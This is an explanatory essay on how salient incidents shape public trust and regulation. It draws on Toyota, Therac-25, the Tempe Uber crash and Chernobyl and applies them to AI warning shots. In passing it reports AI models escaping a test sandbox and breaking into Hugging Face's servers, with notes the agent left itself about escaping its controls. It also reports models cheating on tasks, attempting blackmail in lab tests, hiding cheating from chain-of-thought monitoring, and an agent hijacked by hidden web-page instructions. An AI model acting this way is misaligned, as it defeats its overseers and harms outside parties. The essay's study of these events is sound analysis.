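# How a single salient AI incident reshapes public trust and regulation

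## What makes an incident salient and its cause disputed

A salient incident is a single failure, such as a crash, a poisoning or a computer break-in, that most of the public and the legislature hear about. It can change how customers, courts and regulators treat a whole technology. The loss of trust or the new burdens can also reach firms that had no part in the incident, an effect known as spillover. Toyota went through this in 2009 and 2010, when drivers reported that their cars had sped up on their own, and Boeing did in 2019, after two crashes of its 737 MAX airliner. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, followed in July 2026. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says AI Agent Hacked Startup Platform During Testing*, the company disclosed that two of its AI models had broken out of a test environment and got into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and datasets.

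People rarely wait for an agreed explanation before they react. A cause is disputed when investigators, the firm, courts or experts disagree about it while others are already making decisions. *The Safety Promise and Challenge of Automotive Electronics* (2012), a Transportation Research Board study for the US car-safety regulator NHTSA, includes a chronology that illustrates the delay. A fatal crash near San Diego in August 2009 drew national attention to Toyota. The company recalled millions of vehicles, and Congress held hearings in February and May 2010. NHTSA asked NASA engineers to examine the suspect electronics, and they did not finish until February 2011.

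### Salience and harm

More than 6,000 pedestrians died on American roads in 2018, and few of those deaths made national news. A woman's death in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March made national news because the car that struck her was an Uber test vehicle driving itself.

The amount of harm an incident does is distinct from its signal value, which is how much people learn from it about a risk they did not understand. When an ordinary driver kills a pedestrian, nobody learns anything new about drivers, but the Tempe crash gave much of the public its first information about how automated cars fail. An AI incident can have high signal value while doing hardly any harm. Such an incident is a warning shot if people take it as evidence of much larger harm to come.

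### Behaviour, fault and decision

After a software failure, "What caused it?" can be a question about the behaviour (what the machine did), the fault (which technical defect produced that behaviour) or the decision (whose choice let the defect do harm). Arguments about cause often go wrong because one side is talking about the fault and the other about the decision.

The National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, explained the Tempe crash at each level in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). At the level of behaviour, the system detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact and tracked her until the car hit her at 39 miles per hour. The fault lay partly in the software, which never correctly classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. It also lay partly in the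 braking design, which ruled out emergency braking once a crash had become unavoidable and left the response to the human operator.

The operator was looking at her phone. Uber had switched off the Volvo's own collision warning and automatic emergency braking without fully replacing them, and it supervised its operators poorly. Arizona oversaw the testing too loosely. The board named the operator's inattention as the probable cause and listed Uber's and Arizona's failings as contributing. So people who say the software failed to recognise a pedestrian and people who say the operator was not watching the road are both right.

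The same fault can also harm people in one machine and not in another. In the mid-1980s the Therac-25, a radiation-therapy machine made by the Canadian firm AECL, gave several patients massive overdoses. Leveson and Turner (1993), in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, traced two of the overdoses, both fatal, to a coding error that was also present in an earlier model, the Therac-20. On the Therac-20 the error blew fuses but hurt nobody, because independent hardware circuits kept the beam from turning on. In the Therac-25, AECL relied largely on software for that protection. Most earlier accounts had blamed only a software error. Leveson and Turner thought this was misleading and even dangerous, because AECL could fix each flaw as it came up and still have an unsafe machine.

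Even what happened can be in dispute. Many Toyota owners told NHTSA that the car had surged while they were braking. The agency could find no way for the throttle system to disable the brakes, and it concluded that most such drivers had pressed the wrong pedal.

### Why the fault is hard to find in software

An investigator can still find a frayed throttle cable after an incident, but the Transportation Research Board committee warned that programming errors, intermittent electronic faults and electromagnetic disturbances may leave no trace. NASA's engineers faced this problem with Toyota's electronic throttle. They found two ways it could, in theory, open wide by itself: a software failure that the supervising processor missed, or a pair of sensor faults that together mimicked a pedal press and logged no error code.

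NASA found no evidence that either had happened on the road, but for the sensor faults it had to argue indirectly. Single sensor faults leave error codes, and they should be far more common than pairs of faults that go undetected. If undetected pairs were sending cars out of control, the warranty records should therefore have contained many pedal repairs, and they did not. This is a good argument against a widespread defect, but a weaker one against a claim about one particular car. NASA also conceded that no practical amount of testing can guarantee fault-free software, so people could still suspect the electronics.

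Other faults appear only under conditions that nobody thinks to recreate. In March 1986 a Therac-25 in Tyler, Texas, overdosed a patient and displayed the message "Malfunction 54". Two AECL engineers spent a day running tests but could not reproduce the message, and one of them reportedly said that the machine could not overdose anyone. The hospital resumed treatment on 7 April. Four days later the machine overdosed a second patient, and both patients later died. After the second overdose, the hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, worked with the operator, who remembered exactly what she had typed. After much effort they found that the error occurred when someone corrected the prescription quickly, as an experienced operator would. AECL's engineer still could not reproduce it until Hager told him to type faster.

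Hager had the machine in front of him, but when a commercial AI system fails, most of the evidence is on the developer's computers. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) lists what an investigator would need to explain a failure by an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on its own: activity logs, documentation of the system and access to it, and information about the tools the agent used. Public incident databases depend on voluntary reports and usually lack the sensitive parts, such as the chain of thought, the working text that a model writes before it acts. Officials may therefore ask about records first. *GOP AGs warn OpenAI's Altman to preserve records in AI agent hacking probe* (Mack, 2026) reported on 3 August that state attorneys general had told OpenAI to keep its evidence on the Hugging Face break-in. According to *15 states put OpenAI on notice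 over the Hugging Face hack* (Stan, 2026), 15 attorneys general made the demand, which extended to notes that the agent had left itself about escaping its controls. Such a demand keeps a firm from deleting records but does not give anyone else access to them.

Even full access might not settle the cause. Leveson and Turner traced the Therac-25 error to a single variable that the program failed to recheck after an edit. A trained AI model has no such line of code, because its behaviour comes from numerical weights adjusted in training. In April 2025 OpenAI updated its model GPT-4o and found that it had begun to flatter users excessively. The company had every log and training record but, as Ezell and colleagues point out, could only hypothesise that several changes that had each looked beneficial "may have played a part in tipping the scales" together.

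The cause may also lie partly in the model and partly in its surroundings. If a web page with hidden instructions tricks an agent into sending out private data, the page, the weak filtering of inputs and the agent's misreading of its task all contribute. Ezell and colleagues call these contextual factors, system factors and cognitive errors, respectively. The agent's chain of thought can help investigators tell them apart, but Ezell and colleagues cite evidence that developers who penalise a model for reasoning about cheating may only train it to hide the cheating.

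The cause can remain unknown even after many incidents. Some cars with automated driving features brake hard for no visible reason, and in May 2022 NHTSA told Tesla that it had 758 complaints of such "phantom braking". About a year later, IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks*, written by a former safety adviser to the agency, still described the cause as a mystery. She noted that the same car can behave differently on the same stretch of road at different times of day, possibly because of the angle of the sun.

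### Four reactions among the public

An incident can change attention (how much people think about an issue), trust (here, willingness to rely on a product or firm), policy support (which rules people favour), and actual use. Some of these can change without the others. After a recall, a commuter may worry about her car and think less of its maker, but see no need for a new law and still drive the car to work the next morning because there is no bus.

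Surveys usually record the first three and sales or usage data the last, and readers can easily mistake one for another. Complaints to NHTSA about unintended acceleration rose and fell with recall announcements, hearings and publicised crashes. A count of complaints after a salient incident therefore partly measures attention, and is a poor measure of how often the cars fail.

Perceived risk has parts that can move in opposite directions. *Chernobyl's Effects on the Perceived Risks of Nuclear Power* (McDaniels, 1988) compares a survey of a small sample that happened to be taken just before the reactor accident of April 1986 with a second survey taken just after it. Dread of nuclear power and people's sense that the risk was understood had both gone up, while their rating of its severity had gone down. A single question about whether respondents were "more worried" would not have shown these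 opposing changes.

### Six official responses

Officials have six main instruments, and each requires a different amount of knowledge about the cause.

An emergency order immediately restricts a product or takes it out of use. The agency needs only to believe that the behaviour is dangerous and may recur. Aviation authorities grounded the 737 MAX on that basis in March 2019, long before the final accident reports came out.

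Investigations serve different purposes. The NTSB investigates to prevent the next accident. It assigns no blame, and federal law bars the use of its reports as evidence in a civil suit for damages over the accident. Attorneys general investigate to find out whether someone broke the law. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in to learn whether the company's safety controls had violated consumer-protection law (Kanchwala, *OpenAI Under Investigation Over Hugging Face Hack Tied To Cybersecurity Test*). California also issued a subpoena, Abdullahi reported in October (*California Subpoenas OpenAI Over AI Cybersecurity Risks*, 2026). Legislators investigate partly to decide whether to legislate and partly to show the public that they are responding. Senator Josh Hawley opened a probe with a letter to OpenAI's chief executive on 9 September, citing "new, disturbing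 evidence" (Deccan Chronicle, *OpenAI Faces US Senate Probe into Hugging Face Hack By Rogue AI Agents*, 2026). Opening an investigation shows that officials are paying attention, but it doesn't establish what caused the incident.

A penalty punishes a breach of existing law, usually with a fine. In serious cases American prosecutors may offer a deferred prosecution agreement, in which they charge the firm but drop the charge if it complies with agreed conditions, usually including a penalty.

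In a lawsuit, a private party or a government asks a court to decide who is liable. The parties to a damages suit cannot rely on an NTSB report, so they have to prove the cause again with their own experts, and a jury may reach a different conclusion from the investigators.

An agency rule binds every firm under the regulator, including those whose products never failed. The agency must already have the legal authority to issue the rule, and it normally has to publish a draft and take comments, which can take years. A statute can create new authority, but it needs a majority in the legislature. Political scientists therefore pay most attention to statutes when they study focusing events and policy windows. A focusing event is a sudden, rare, harmful event that draws the public and policymakers to a problem at the same time. A policy window is a short period in which a problem, a ready proposal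 and political will coincide.

### Whether the rule was coming anyway

A rule that follows an incident may have been coming anyway, so the incident did not necessarily cause it. After the Toyota crisis, NHTSA planned to require event data recorders, the "black boxes" of cars, in all light vehicles, to change its standard for keyless ignitions, and to study pedal placement. The Transportation Research Board committee had spoken to the officials concerned, but it wrote only that these plans "appear to have been influenced" by the episode. A stronger claim would face the counterfactual problem, because nobody can observe what NHTSA would have done without the crisis.

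Some kinds of evidence reduce uncertainty about an incident's effects more than others. A timeline can rule out an incident as the origin of a proposal if the draft is older than the incident, but it cannot show that an incident caused anything. Official documents and speeches record the reasons people gave. These are some evidence of influence, but a legislator who has wanted a bill for years has good reason to mention a recent disaster anyway. Surveys from just before and just after an event, such as McDaniels's, leave little time for other influences. They are scarce because nobody knows when an incident will happen, and they measure opinion, not law. Experiments that randomly assign people to read about a failure or not can isolate the story's effect on what those people say, but researchers cannot run such an experiment on Congress.

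Outside the laboratory, comparison groups come closest to showing what effect an incident had. Difference-in-differences estimates an event's effect by comparing the change in an affected group with the change in an unaffected group over the same period. It works only if the two groups would have changed in parallel without the event.

In October 2009, a Los Angeles hospital disclosed that its CT scanners had given more than 200 patients up to eight times the normal dose of radiation. The *New York Times* ran over 20 articles on this and similar accidents in two years. The Food and Drug Administration found that the hospitals had misconfigured the scanners, and the courts cleared the manufacturers. Patent applications in radiation-safety classes nevertheless more than doubled relative to other classes of the same technology, as the economists Galasso and Luo report in Brookings' *Risk perception,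 tort liability, and emerging technologies*. They compared the change in safety patents with the change in other patents. For example, if safety applications rose from 10 to 24 a year after an accident while image-quality applications rose from 10 to 13, the estimated effect would be 14 minus 3, or 11 a year.

That is strong evidence that an incident can affect an industry whose products were not at fault. But if firms moved engineers from image quality to radiation safety, the accidents also depressed the comparison group, and the estimate is too high. Galasso and Luo's second study, of medical implants in the 1990s, had a cleaner comparison. Lawsuits had frightened material suppliers away from implant makers but not from makers of other devices, and implant patenting fell about 35 percent below the level it would have reached had it kept pace with patenting for other devices.

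A national statute usually has no comparison group, because the law and the news coverage reach everyone at once. Claims that an incident "led to" a federal law therefore rest mostly on timelines and documents, and deserve less confidence than claims about effects on patents or prices.

### The main cases

In the table, "settled" refers to the account of what physically or technically happened. People may still dispute who was responsible.

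| Case | Date | Harm | State of the cause | First official act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tylenol poisonings | September–October 1982 | Seven deaths in the Chicago area | Settled: someone put cyanide into the capsules; no court has convicted anyone of the killings | Public warnings from health officials, within days |
| Toyota unintended acceleration | Crash of 28 August 2009 | Four deaths in that crash; others alleged | A floor mat trapped the pedal in that crash; the role of electronics in other cases disputed | NHTSA warning to owners about floor mats, September 2009 |
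| Boeing 737 MAX | 29 October 2018 and 10 March 2019 | 346 deaths | Settled: flight-control software acted on false sensor readings and pushed the nose down | Emergency directive from the US aviation regulator, November 2018 |
| Uber test vehicle, Tempe | 18 March 2018 | One death | Settled by the NTSB in November 2019 | NTSB investigation, March 2018 |
| Character.AI chatbot | February 2024 | Suicide of a 14-year-old user in Florida | Disputed: whether the chatbot contributed | Federal court case, after his mother sued in October 2024 |
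| OpenAI and Hugging Face | July 2026 | Break-in to a company's servers | OpenAI acknowledges the break-in; the adequacy of its safeguards disputed | Demand by 15 state attorneys general to preserve evidence, reported 3 August 2026, among the earliest |

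## Theories of how one event changes opinion and law

Political scientists have mostly studied how an incident puts a problem on the legislature's agenda, while psychologists have mostly studied how it changes what people believe about a risk. They disagree about whether attention to an incident has lasting effects, and about whether a large reaction to a small accident is a mistake.

### Problems, proposals and political will

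The political scientist John Kingdon coined the term "focusing event" in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984). He described policymaking as three streams that flow more or less independently. The problem stream consists of conditions that officials might act on, which they notice through statistics, feedback on existing programmes, or crises. In the policy stream, specialists work out proposals, often years before anyone wants them. The politics stream consists of elections, interest groups and officials' sense of the national mood. When the three streams come together, a policy window opens, and people who have been waiting with a proposal can push it through.

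A disaster directly affects only what Kingdon calls the problem stream. If he is right, even a terrible accident should lead to hearings but no law when nobody has a workable proposal or the majority opposes legislation. It would count against his theory if legislators regularly wrote major laws from scratch after an accident.

Thomas Birkland tightened Kingdon's loose definition of a focusing event in the 1990s so that researchers could test it. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) points out that Birkland's definition includes events that only reveal possible future harm, and that the harm must fall on a particular place or community. Because the public and policymakers learn of the event at the same time, officials and firms have little time to settle the matter quietly. Birkland called such events "potential" focusing events because nobody can tell beforehand which ones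 will change the agenda. His definition would be much less useful if slow-building problems that officials hear about first had the same effects.

COVID-19 is a good test because it fits the definition badly. It was not sudden, it struck everywhere, and American health officials knew about it before the public did. DeLeo and colleagues counted mentions of COVID-19 and four other diseases in the *New York Times* and the *Congressional Record* from 1995 to 2020. Rising COVID-19 cases had a much larger effect on both counts than any other outbreak did. Congress also passed eleven pandemic laws between March and August 2020. An event can evidently dominate the agenda without being sudden if case numbers climb fast enough. But those laws funded relief, testing and treatment, and none was designed to prevent the next pandemic.

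Events also often draw attention without leading to a new law. School shootings in the United States put gun policy on the agenda but seldom change it, because organised groups on each side quickly promote their own account of the problem. DeLeo and colleagues also cite research in which windows for policy change seldom opened after a single event, but opened after people had experienced the same problem several times. An incident that seems to have changed the law by itself may therefore have been the last of a series. Most aviation authorities, for example, grounded the 737 MAX only after its second crash.

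### What remains when attention fades

The economist Anthony Downs doubted that public attention lasts long enough to solve many problems. *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972) describes an "issue-attention cycle" of five stages. At first, only experts care about a problem. Then a dramatic event alarms the public, which believes that the government can quickly fix it. In the third stage, people realise what a solution would cost, often to themselves. In the fourth, they grow discouraged or bored, and another issue takes over. In the fifth, the problem gets only occasional bursts of interest. If Downs is right, attention should fall even when the problem has not improved. An issue that held the public's attention until it was solved would be a counterexample.

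*In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (Peters and Hogwood, 1985) examined what the government does during and after such a cycle. It recorded 2,071 occasions between 1933 and 1982 on which the US federal government created, replaced or abolished an organisation, and sorted them by policy area. These changes came in waves. For example, two-thirds of the changes to environmental organisations fell in the 1970s and early 1980s. For five areas that peaked in the 1940s or 1960s, the paper could also compare activity before and after the peak decade, and found that it was on average 66 percent higher afterwards.

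A likely reason is that a new agency has a budget, as well as staff and clients who resist its abolition and keep drawing attention to the issue it handles. A short burst of attention can therefore have lasting effects if it leads to a new organisation. But Peters and Hogwood measured whole policy areas over decades, and a world war and a depression caused some of the largest peaks, so their result does not show that a single crash or leak can have the same effect.

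### How much one death can tell people

Neither Kingdon nor Downs explains why one accident alarms the public and a deadlier one does not. In *Perception of Risk* (1987), the psychologist Paul Slovic attributed the difference to signal value, the degree to which people take an accident as a sign of worse to come. According to Slovic, a small accident in a nuclear reactor has high signal value, while a train wreck may kill many people and cause little wider disturbance. If he is right, public reaction should depend more on how unfamiliar and dreaded the technology is than on the number of deaths.

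Such a reaction can be rational. Suppose people expect a new kind of automated car to kill one person per 100 million miles, and the first death comes after only 3 million. The less evidence they had for their estimate, the more they should revise it.

Bayesian updating, the standard rule for combining earlier beliefs with new evidence, makes this exact. A gamma distribution is a convenient way to describe uncertainty about a rate. Its shape, *a*, works like a count of deaths already seen, and its exposure, *b*, works like the miles in which they happened. The estimated rate is *a* ÷ *b*. After *k* deaths in *t* further miles, the estimate becomes (*a* + *k*) ÷ (*b* + *t*).

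An engineer's estimate might rest on evidence worth 100 million miles, so that *a* is 1 and *b* is 100 million. After the death, her estimate is 2 ÷ 103 million, or about 1.9 deaths per 100 million miles. A member of the public might start from the same estimate, but his is a guess worth only 10 million miles, so that *a* is 0.1 and *b* is 10 million. His new estimate is 1.1 ÷ 13 million, or about 8.5 deaths per 100 million miles.

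| Evidence behind the first estimate | Estimate before | After 3 million miles with one death | After 3 million miles with no death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worth 100 million miles (shape 1) | 1 | 1.9 | 0.97 |
| Worth 10 million miles (shape 0.1) | 1 | 8.5 | 0.77 |

*Estimates are deaths per 100 million miles.*

Both have reasoned correctly, although his estimate is now more than four times hers. So a large public reaction to one event can be rational when people knew little beforehand, and experts who stay calm may just have had more data, rather than reasoned better.

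The answer also depends on which miles people count. If other firms' automated cars had driven another 7 million miles without a death, and people counted those too, the second estimate would fall from 8.5 to 5.5. Whether people should count those miles depends on whether the other cars share the fault. Nobody knows that while the cause is in dispute, so spillover is sometimes reasonable.

Perceived risk can also rise without much new information. According to Birkland's *Disasters, Catastrophes, and Policy Failure in the Homeland Security Era*, specialists learned little about terrorism from the attacks of September 11, 2001, but the attacks greatly changed the public's view of it. This change may have been partly a correction, since Birkland allows that the public had arguably paid too little attention to terrorism before.

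### Why trust falls faster than it rises

Slovic argued in *Perceived Risk, Trust, and Democracy* (1993) that people lose trust more easily than they gain it. He gave college students 45 imaginary news reports about a nuclear plant near their homes and asked how much each would raise or lower their trust in its managers. Bad news had much more effect than good news. The only good news with a substantial effect was that a board of local citizens had the legal power to close the plant.

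He gave several reasons. Bad events are visible and specific, whereas a day of safe operation is hardly an event. People give bad news more weight and find its sources more believable. Once they distrust a firm, they also avoid it, so they never see the evidence that might change their minds.

The table above shows the same asymmetry, although it assumes no bias. One death raises the estimates far more than three million safe miles lower them, which is only slightly. After the death, the cars would have to drive another 97 million miles without killing anyone before either estimate returned to 1. Part of the asymmetry Slovic found may therefore be ordinary learning about rare failures.

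To show that people are biased as well, a researcher would have to compare good and bad news that is equally specific and equally surprising. Slovic did not match his reports this way. Many of the bad ones described particular acts, such as falsifying records, while many of the good ones described routine operation, such as a year without safety problems. The good report about a citizens' board was both specific and surprising, and it did raise trust.

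### Amplification and cascades

Most people learn about an accident from someone else. *The Social Amplification of Risk* (1988), by Roger Kasperson, Paul Slovic and colleagues, describes how journalists, scientists, agencies, campaigners and friends each select some facts about the event, interpret them and pass them on, which can make the risk seem larger or smaller. The public's response then has further effects, such as lost sales, lawsuits and new rules, and these can spread from the firm to its industry and to other technologies.

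This theory describes spillover well but is hard to prove wrong. A strong reaction counts as amplification and a weak one as attenuation, so the theory can explain any outcome after the fact. It can be tested only when someone predicts which events the public will amplify. Slovic's signal value is one way to make that prediction.

In *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (1999), the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued that public alarm about a danger can reinforce itself. People judge how common something is partly by how easily they can think of an example, which psychologists call the availability heuristic. When a few people voice alarm about a danger, others who know little about it take their alarm as evidence and repeat it. That makes the danger even easier to call to mind, so more people join in. Some who privately doubt the danger keep quiet or go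 along because they do not want to seem callous. Activists, journalists and firms that understand this process can start it deliberately.

Kuran and Sunstein's best-known example is Love Canal, a neighbourhood in Niagara Falls, New York, beside a buried chemical dump. In their account, publicity in the late 1970s built a national fear of toxic waste and helped bring about the Superfund clean-up law of 1980, although evidence that the dump had made residents ill remained weak.

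A cascade and a rational response to a signal can look the same in an opinion poll, but repeated coverage of the same facts should keep changing opinion only in a cascade. Ten articles about the same crash are evidence of only one crash. If the coverage led the member of the public in the earlier example to count one death as three, his estimate would rise to about 24 instead of 8.5. Evidence that opinion keeps moving while the press reports no new facts would therefore favour Kuran and Sunstein's theory. Evidence that people say the same things in private as in public would count against the reputational part of it.

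### Earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and reactor accidents

Birkland, in *After Disaster*, compared the political effects of these four kinds of event. American governments have learned much more from earthquakes than from hurricanes, though both kill people and destroy property. Birkland's lecture slides, *The Politics of Natural and Unnatural Hazards* (2005), match laws to the earthquakes that preceded them. The Long Beach earthquake of 1933 led to the Field Act, which required safer school buildings. After the San Fernando earthquake of 1971, California passed laws on hospitals, on building near faults and on instruments to measure shaking. Congress created a national earthquake programme in 1977 but no equivalent for windstorms until 2004.

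He gave several reasons for the difference. Earthquake engineers and seismologists formed a large professional community that had wanted a national programme for years. Nobody can predict earthquakes, so people dread them more and have more reason to prepare buildings in advance, whereas before a hurricane they can board up the windows and leave. Engineers can also make a building resist shaking, but the best protection from hurricanes often involves unpopular limits on where people may build.

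Congressional testimony fits this explanation. Witnesses mostly discussed disaster relief when the subject was a particular earthquake, and the national programme to reduce earthquake damage when it was not. Hurricane witnesses mostly discussed relief whether or not a particular hurricane was the subject. It seems that the professionals kept prevention on the agenda between disasters, and the disasters gave them opportunities.

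Hurricane Andrew, which devastated the area south of Miami in 1992, was the exception. It exposed shoddy construction, poor enforcement of building codes and insurers' inability to cover such losses. Florida strengthened the local code and set up a catastrophe fund, and in 1999 it began spending $10 million a year to reduce hurricane damage.

Birkland's list of laws suggests that earthquakes can prompt legislation, but like any timeline, it does not prove cause. He counts the 1964 Alaska earthquake among the causes of the 1977 national programme, though thirteen years is a long time for a policy window to stay open. He also picked his earthquakes because policy had changed after them, so the list does not show how often earthquakes lead to no policy change.

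The contrast between oil spills and nuclear accidents is harder to explain by professional expertise, since both industries had plenty of it. Birkland (1998), in *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting*, attributed such differences to the nature of the event and the make-up of the groups already active in the policy area. When the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska in March 1989, television showed birds and otters covered in oil. People argued about whether to blame the captain, the company or the government, but nobody could deny the damage. Congress, which had been deadlocked over oil-spill bills for years, passed the Oil Pollution Act in 1990.

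The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, in March 1979 caused no such visible damage. Very little radiation escaped and nobody died at the time, although about 140,000 people fled. Supporters and opponents of nuclear power had been fighting for years, and each side saw the accident as confirming what it already believed. Supporters could say that the containment had worked, and opponents could say that the country had come close to a catastrophe.

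Congress passed no law comparable to the Oil Pollution Act after the Three Mile Island accident, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission used its existing authority to change its rules on operator training and emergency planning. Within nine months, the industry set up its own inspection body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. No new reactor won approval until 2012, but the accident was not the only cause, since utilities had begun cancelling orders before it.

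### When incidents have led to treaties

Chernobyl led to two treaties within five months, while Three Mile Island led to none. The Soviet reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, and its fallout spread across Europe. Moscow admitted the accident two days later, only after Swedish instruments had detected the radiation. In September governments adopted one convention on early notice of nuclear accidents and another on assistance.

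They could move this fast because the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) already existed. It employed both nuclear engineers and lawyers who could draft a treaty, and the Soviet Union was a member. Three Mile Island had led to no agreement of its own, but the institute that American utilities set up after it became the model for a worldwide association of nuclear operators, which was part of the response to the later accident.

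Governments also had much to build on when they signed the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer in September 1987. Chemists warned in 1974 that chlorofluorocarbons, used in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy ozone, and industry resisted rules for a decade. In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. By then the United Nations Environment Programme had a forum for negotiation. DuPont, the leading manufacturer, came to support controls as it saw a market for substitutes.

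COVID-19 did far more harm than any of these events, but the members of the World Health Organization negotiated for more than three years before adopting a pandemic agreement in 2025. The United States stayed out, and the agreement has no means of enforcement. Disputes between the United States and China, including one over where the virus came from, made cooperation harder.

These cases suggest five conditions that make an international agreement more likely:

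- an existing institution that can bring governments together and draft a text
- clear evidence of what caused the harm
- harm that crosses borders
- political interests that point the same way
- a solution that governments can adopt quickly

The conditions do not hold in every case. Scientists were still arguing about the cause of the Antarctic ozone hole when governments signed the Montreal Protocol, so agreement on the cause helps but is not essential. The Fukushima accident of 2011 received the same maximum severity rating as Chernobyl, and the IAEA already existed to respond, but its members agreed only on a voluntary plan, perhaps partly because the treaties from 1986 already covered the most obvious gap. With so few cases, it is also easy to find five differences between the successes and the failures by chance.

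On this record, an AI incident would not easily change opinion or law. Its cause would probably be harder to establish than that of a reactor explosion, and no AI body has both technical staff and the IAEA's ability to convene rival governments.

### The dispute over AI warning shots

Many people who work on AI policy expect a warning shot to move governments anyway. The risk of losing control of an advanced AI system sounds like science fiction to many legislators, and rules against a hypothetical danger are hard to defend to the firms that must pay for them. After an incident, supporters of regulation can point to something that has gone wrong. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has written that the case for much stronger action will depend on better evidence of imminent, concrete danger. In Kingdon's terms, people who expect a warning shot to work think the problem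 stream has been missing.

Others think governments may not need a disaster to act. Losing control of AI would kill politicians along with everyone else, so politicians who understood the danger might treat it as they would the threat of war. Job losses could also turn voters against AI without any accident.

The sceptical case appears in *Will there be warning shots?*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It first argues that the signs will be ambiguous. AI models had already cheated on tasks and, in laboratory tests, tried to blackmail their operators, with little public reaction. Developers can nearly always say that the scenario was contrived or that they have trained the behaviour away.

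The second argument starts from Yudkowsky and Soares's belief that a superintelligent AI, one far more capable than any human, would not make a clumsy attempt that people could stop. A survivable disaster would therefore come from a weaker system, and people could draw the wrong lesson from it. For example, if a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, AI companies might argue that they must hurry to build better defences.

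The supplement also gives historical reasons to expect a poor response. Some virologists make viruses more dangerous to study them, and experts had warned before 2020 that such work might start a pandemic. COVID-19 may have come from a laboratory accident, yet governments did not ban the research worldwide, and the subject became more partisan. After September 11, the United States invaded Iraq, which had little to do with the attacks, because some officials had long wanted to.

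Birkland's study of emergency management further supports this last point. Firefighters and other emergency workers responded reasonably well to the September 11 attacks, given their scale. Congress nevertheless moved the federal disaster agency, FEMA, into the new Department of Homeland Security, which focused mainly on terrorism. Birkland argues that this move reduced the country's ability to deal with natural disasters, a weakness that Hurricane Katrina exposed in 2005. He also notes that FEMA had begun to decline before the attacks, so they were not the only cause.

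The optimists and the sceptics disagree less about the mechanism than it seems. The invasion of Iraq is an example of Kingdon's theory, since a prepared group attached its proposal to a problem it did not fit. The two sides disagree about whose proposal will be ready when an AI incident comes. The sceptics' prediction of indifference has held up less well. The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 brought a demand from 15 state attorneys general within weeks, although an investigation is still far from a law.

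### A race in which the cost of disaster cancels out

Even a warning shot that convinced every AI developer of the danger might not slow them down, according to a model that the finance scholar David Tan first circulated in December 2025. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) considers two players racing to deploy artificial general intelligence, AI that can do any intellectual task a human can.

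Deployment costs the leader *I*. With probability *π* the AI is safe and produces a prize worth *V*, of which the follower gets a share *S*. Otherwise there is a catastrophe that costs each player *D*. Their expected payoffs are:

Leader: (1 − *S*)*πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I*

Follower: *SπV* − (1 − *π*)*D*

Each player compares the payoff from leading with the payoff from following. Both payoffs include the term (1 − *π*)*D*, so it cancels out. Leading is better whenever *V* is greater than *I* ÷ [(1 − 2*S*)*π*], however large the catastrophe.

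If the winner takes everything (*S* = 0), the AI has an 80 percent chance of being safe, deployment costs 10, a catastrophe costs 100 and the prize is worth 30, then the leader expects to lose 6 and the follower 20. Both players therefore want to lead. If a warning shot convinces them that a catastrophe would cost 300, the leader expects to lose 46 and the follower 60, so leading is still better by 14.

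Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the range of prizes at which players deploy despite an expected loss. In this example it runs from 12.5 to 37.5 before the warning shot and from 12.5 to 87.5 after it. Players deploy at the same prizes as before, but deploying now brings an expected loss at more of them.

The algebra is correct, but the result depends on assuming that there are two risk-neutral players, that the loser gets almost nothing, and that a catastrophe is equally likely and equally costly whoever deploys. If one player thinks its own AI is safer than its rival's, *D* no longer cancels out and that player will deploy for a smaller prize. With an 80 percent chance of safety for its own AI and 75 percent for its rival's, the player in the example would deploy for a prize of 6.25 instead of 12.5, and a larger *D* would lower that threshold further. A player that thought its rival's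 AI was safer would have a reason to hold back, but AI companies rarely say that a rival's AI is safer than their own.

Tan also treats a warning shot as news about how bad a catastrophe would be. It might equally be news about how likely one is, and *π*, the probability of safety, does not cancel out. If the incident cut the players' estimate of *π* from 80 to 50 percent, the prize needed to start a deployment would rise from 12.5 to 20. This would restrain deployment somewhat, but much less than the danger would justify.

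Governments could change the result by changing the payoffs. One of Tan's proposals is a large deposit that a developer forfeits if it deploys without a safety certificate. Only the leader would bear this cost, so it would not cancel out. He calculates that the deposit would have to equal 2*D*, and admits that nobody could pay that much for a global catastrophe. But his formula applies the penalty only when the AI proves unsafe. If the developer lost the deposit for any uncertified deployment, as he proposes elsewhere, 2(1 − *π*)*D* would be enough. In the example, that is 40 instead of 200.

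His other proposal is to share the prize. If the follower were guaranteed 40 percent of it, the players in the example would wait until deployment was worthwhile for both together, and with equal shares neither would have any reason to go first. Tan thinks a warning shot could still matter if it led governments to adopt measures like these. His model is therefore compatible with the optimists' view of legislatures and contradicts only the hope that developers will slow down by themselves.

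The most important assumption is that the race is already under way, so a player who doesn't lead must follow. In the example, two players who both held back would each get zero, which is better than an expected loss of 6. Each would wait if it could be sure that the other would. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), at the research organisation RAND, modelled the decision before either side has committed itself. According to Tan, they found that mutual restraint becomes stable once the harm from a catastrophe exceeds the advantage of being first. A warning shot that raised *D* could then stop the race.

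Reliable monitoring could recreate that situation later, because a leader that can see its rival is years behind has time to make its system safe. Tan warns that monitoring could also backfire near the end, when a player that sees it is about to lose may rush out an unsafe system.

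## Toyota's unintended acceleration crisis, 2009–2014

Toyota recalled nearly eight million vehicles in the United States in 2009 and 2010 because a floor mat or a sticking pedal could hold the throttle open. Many owners, lawyers and engineers suspected that the cars' electronics were also at fault, and that dispute remains unsettled. Toyota lost its best-known trial over the electronics, but it paid its largest penalty for misleading the public about the mats and pedals.

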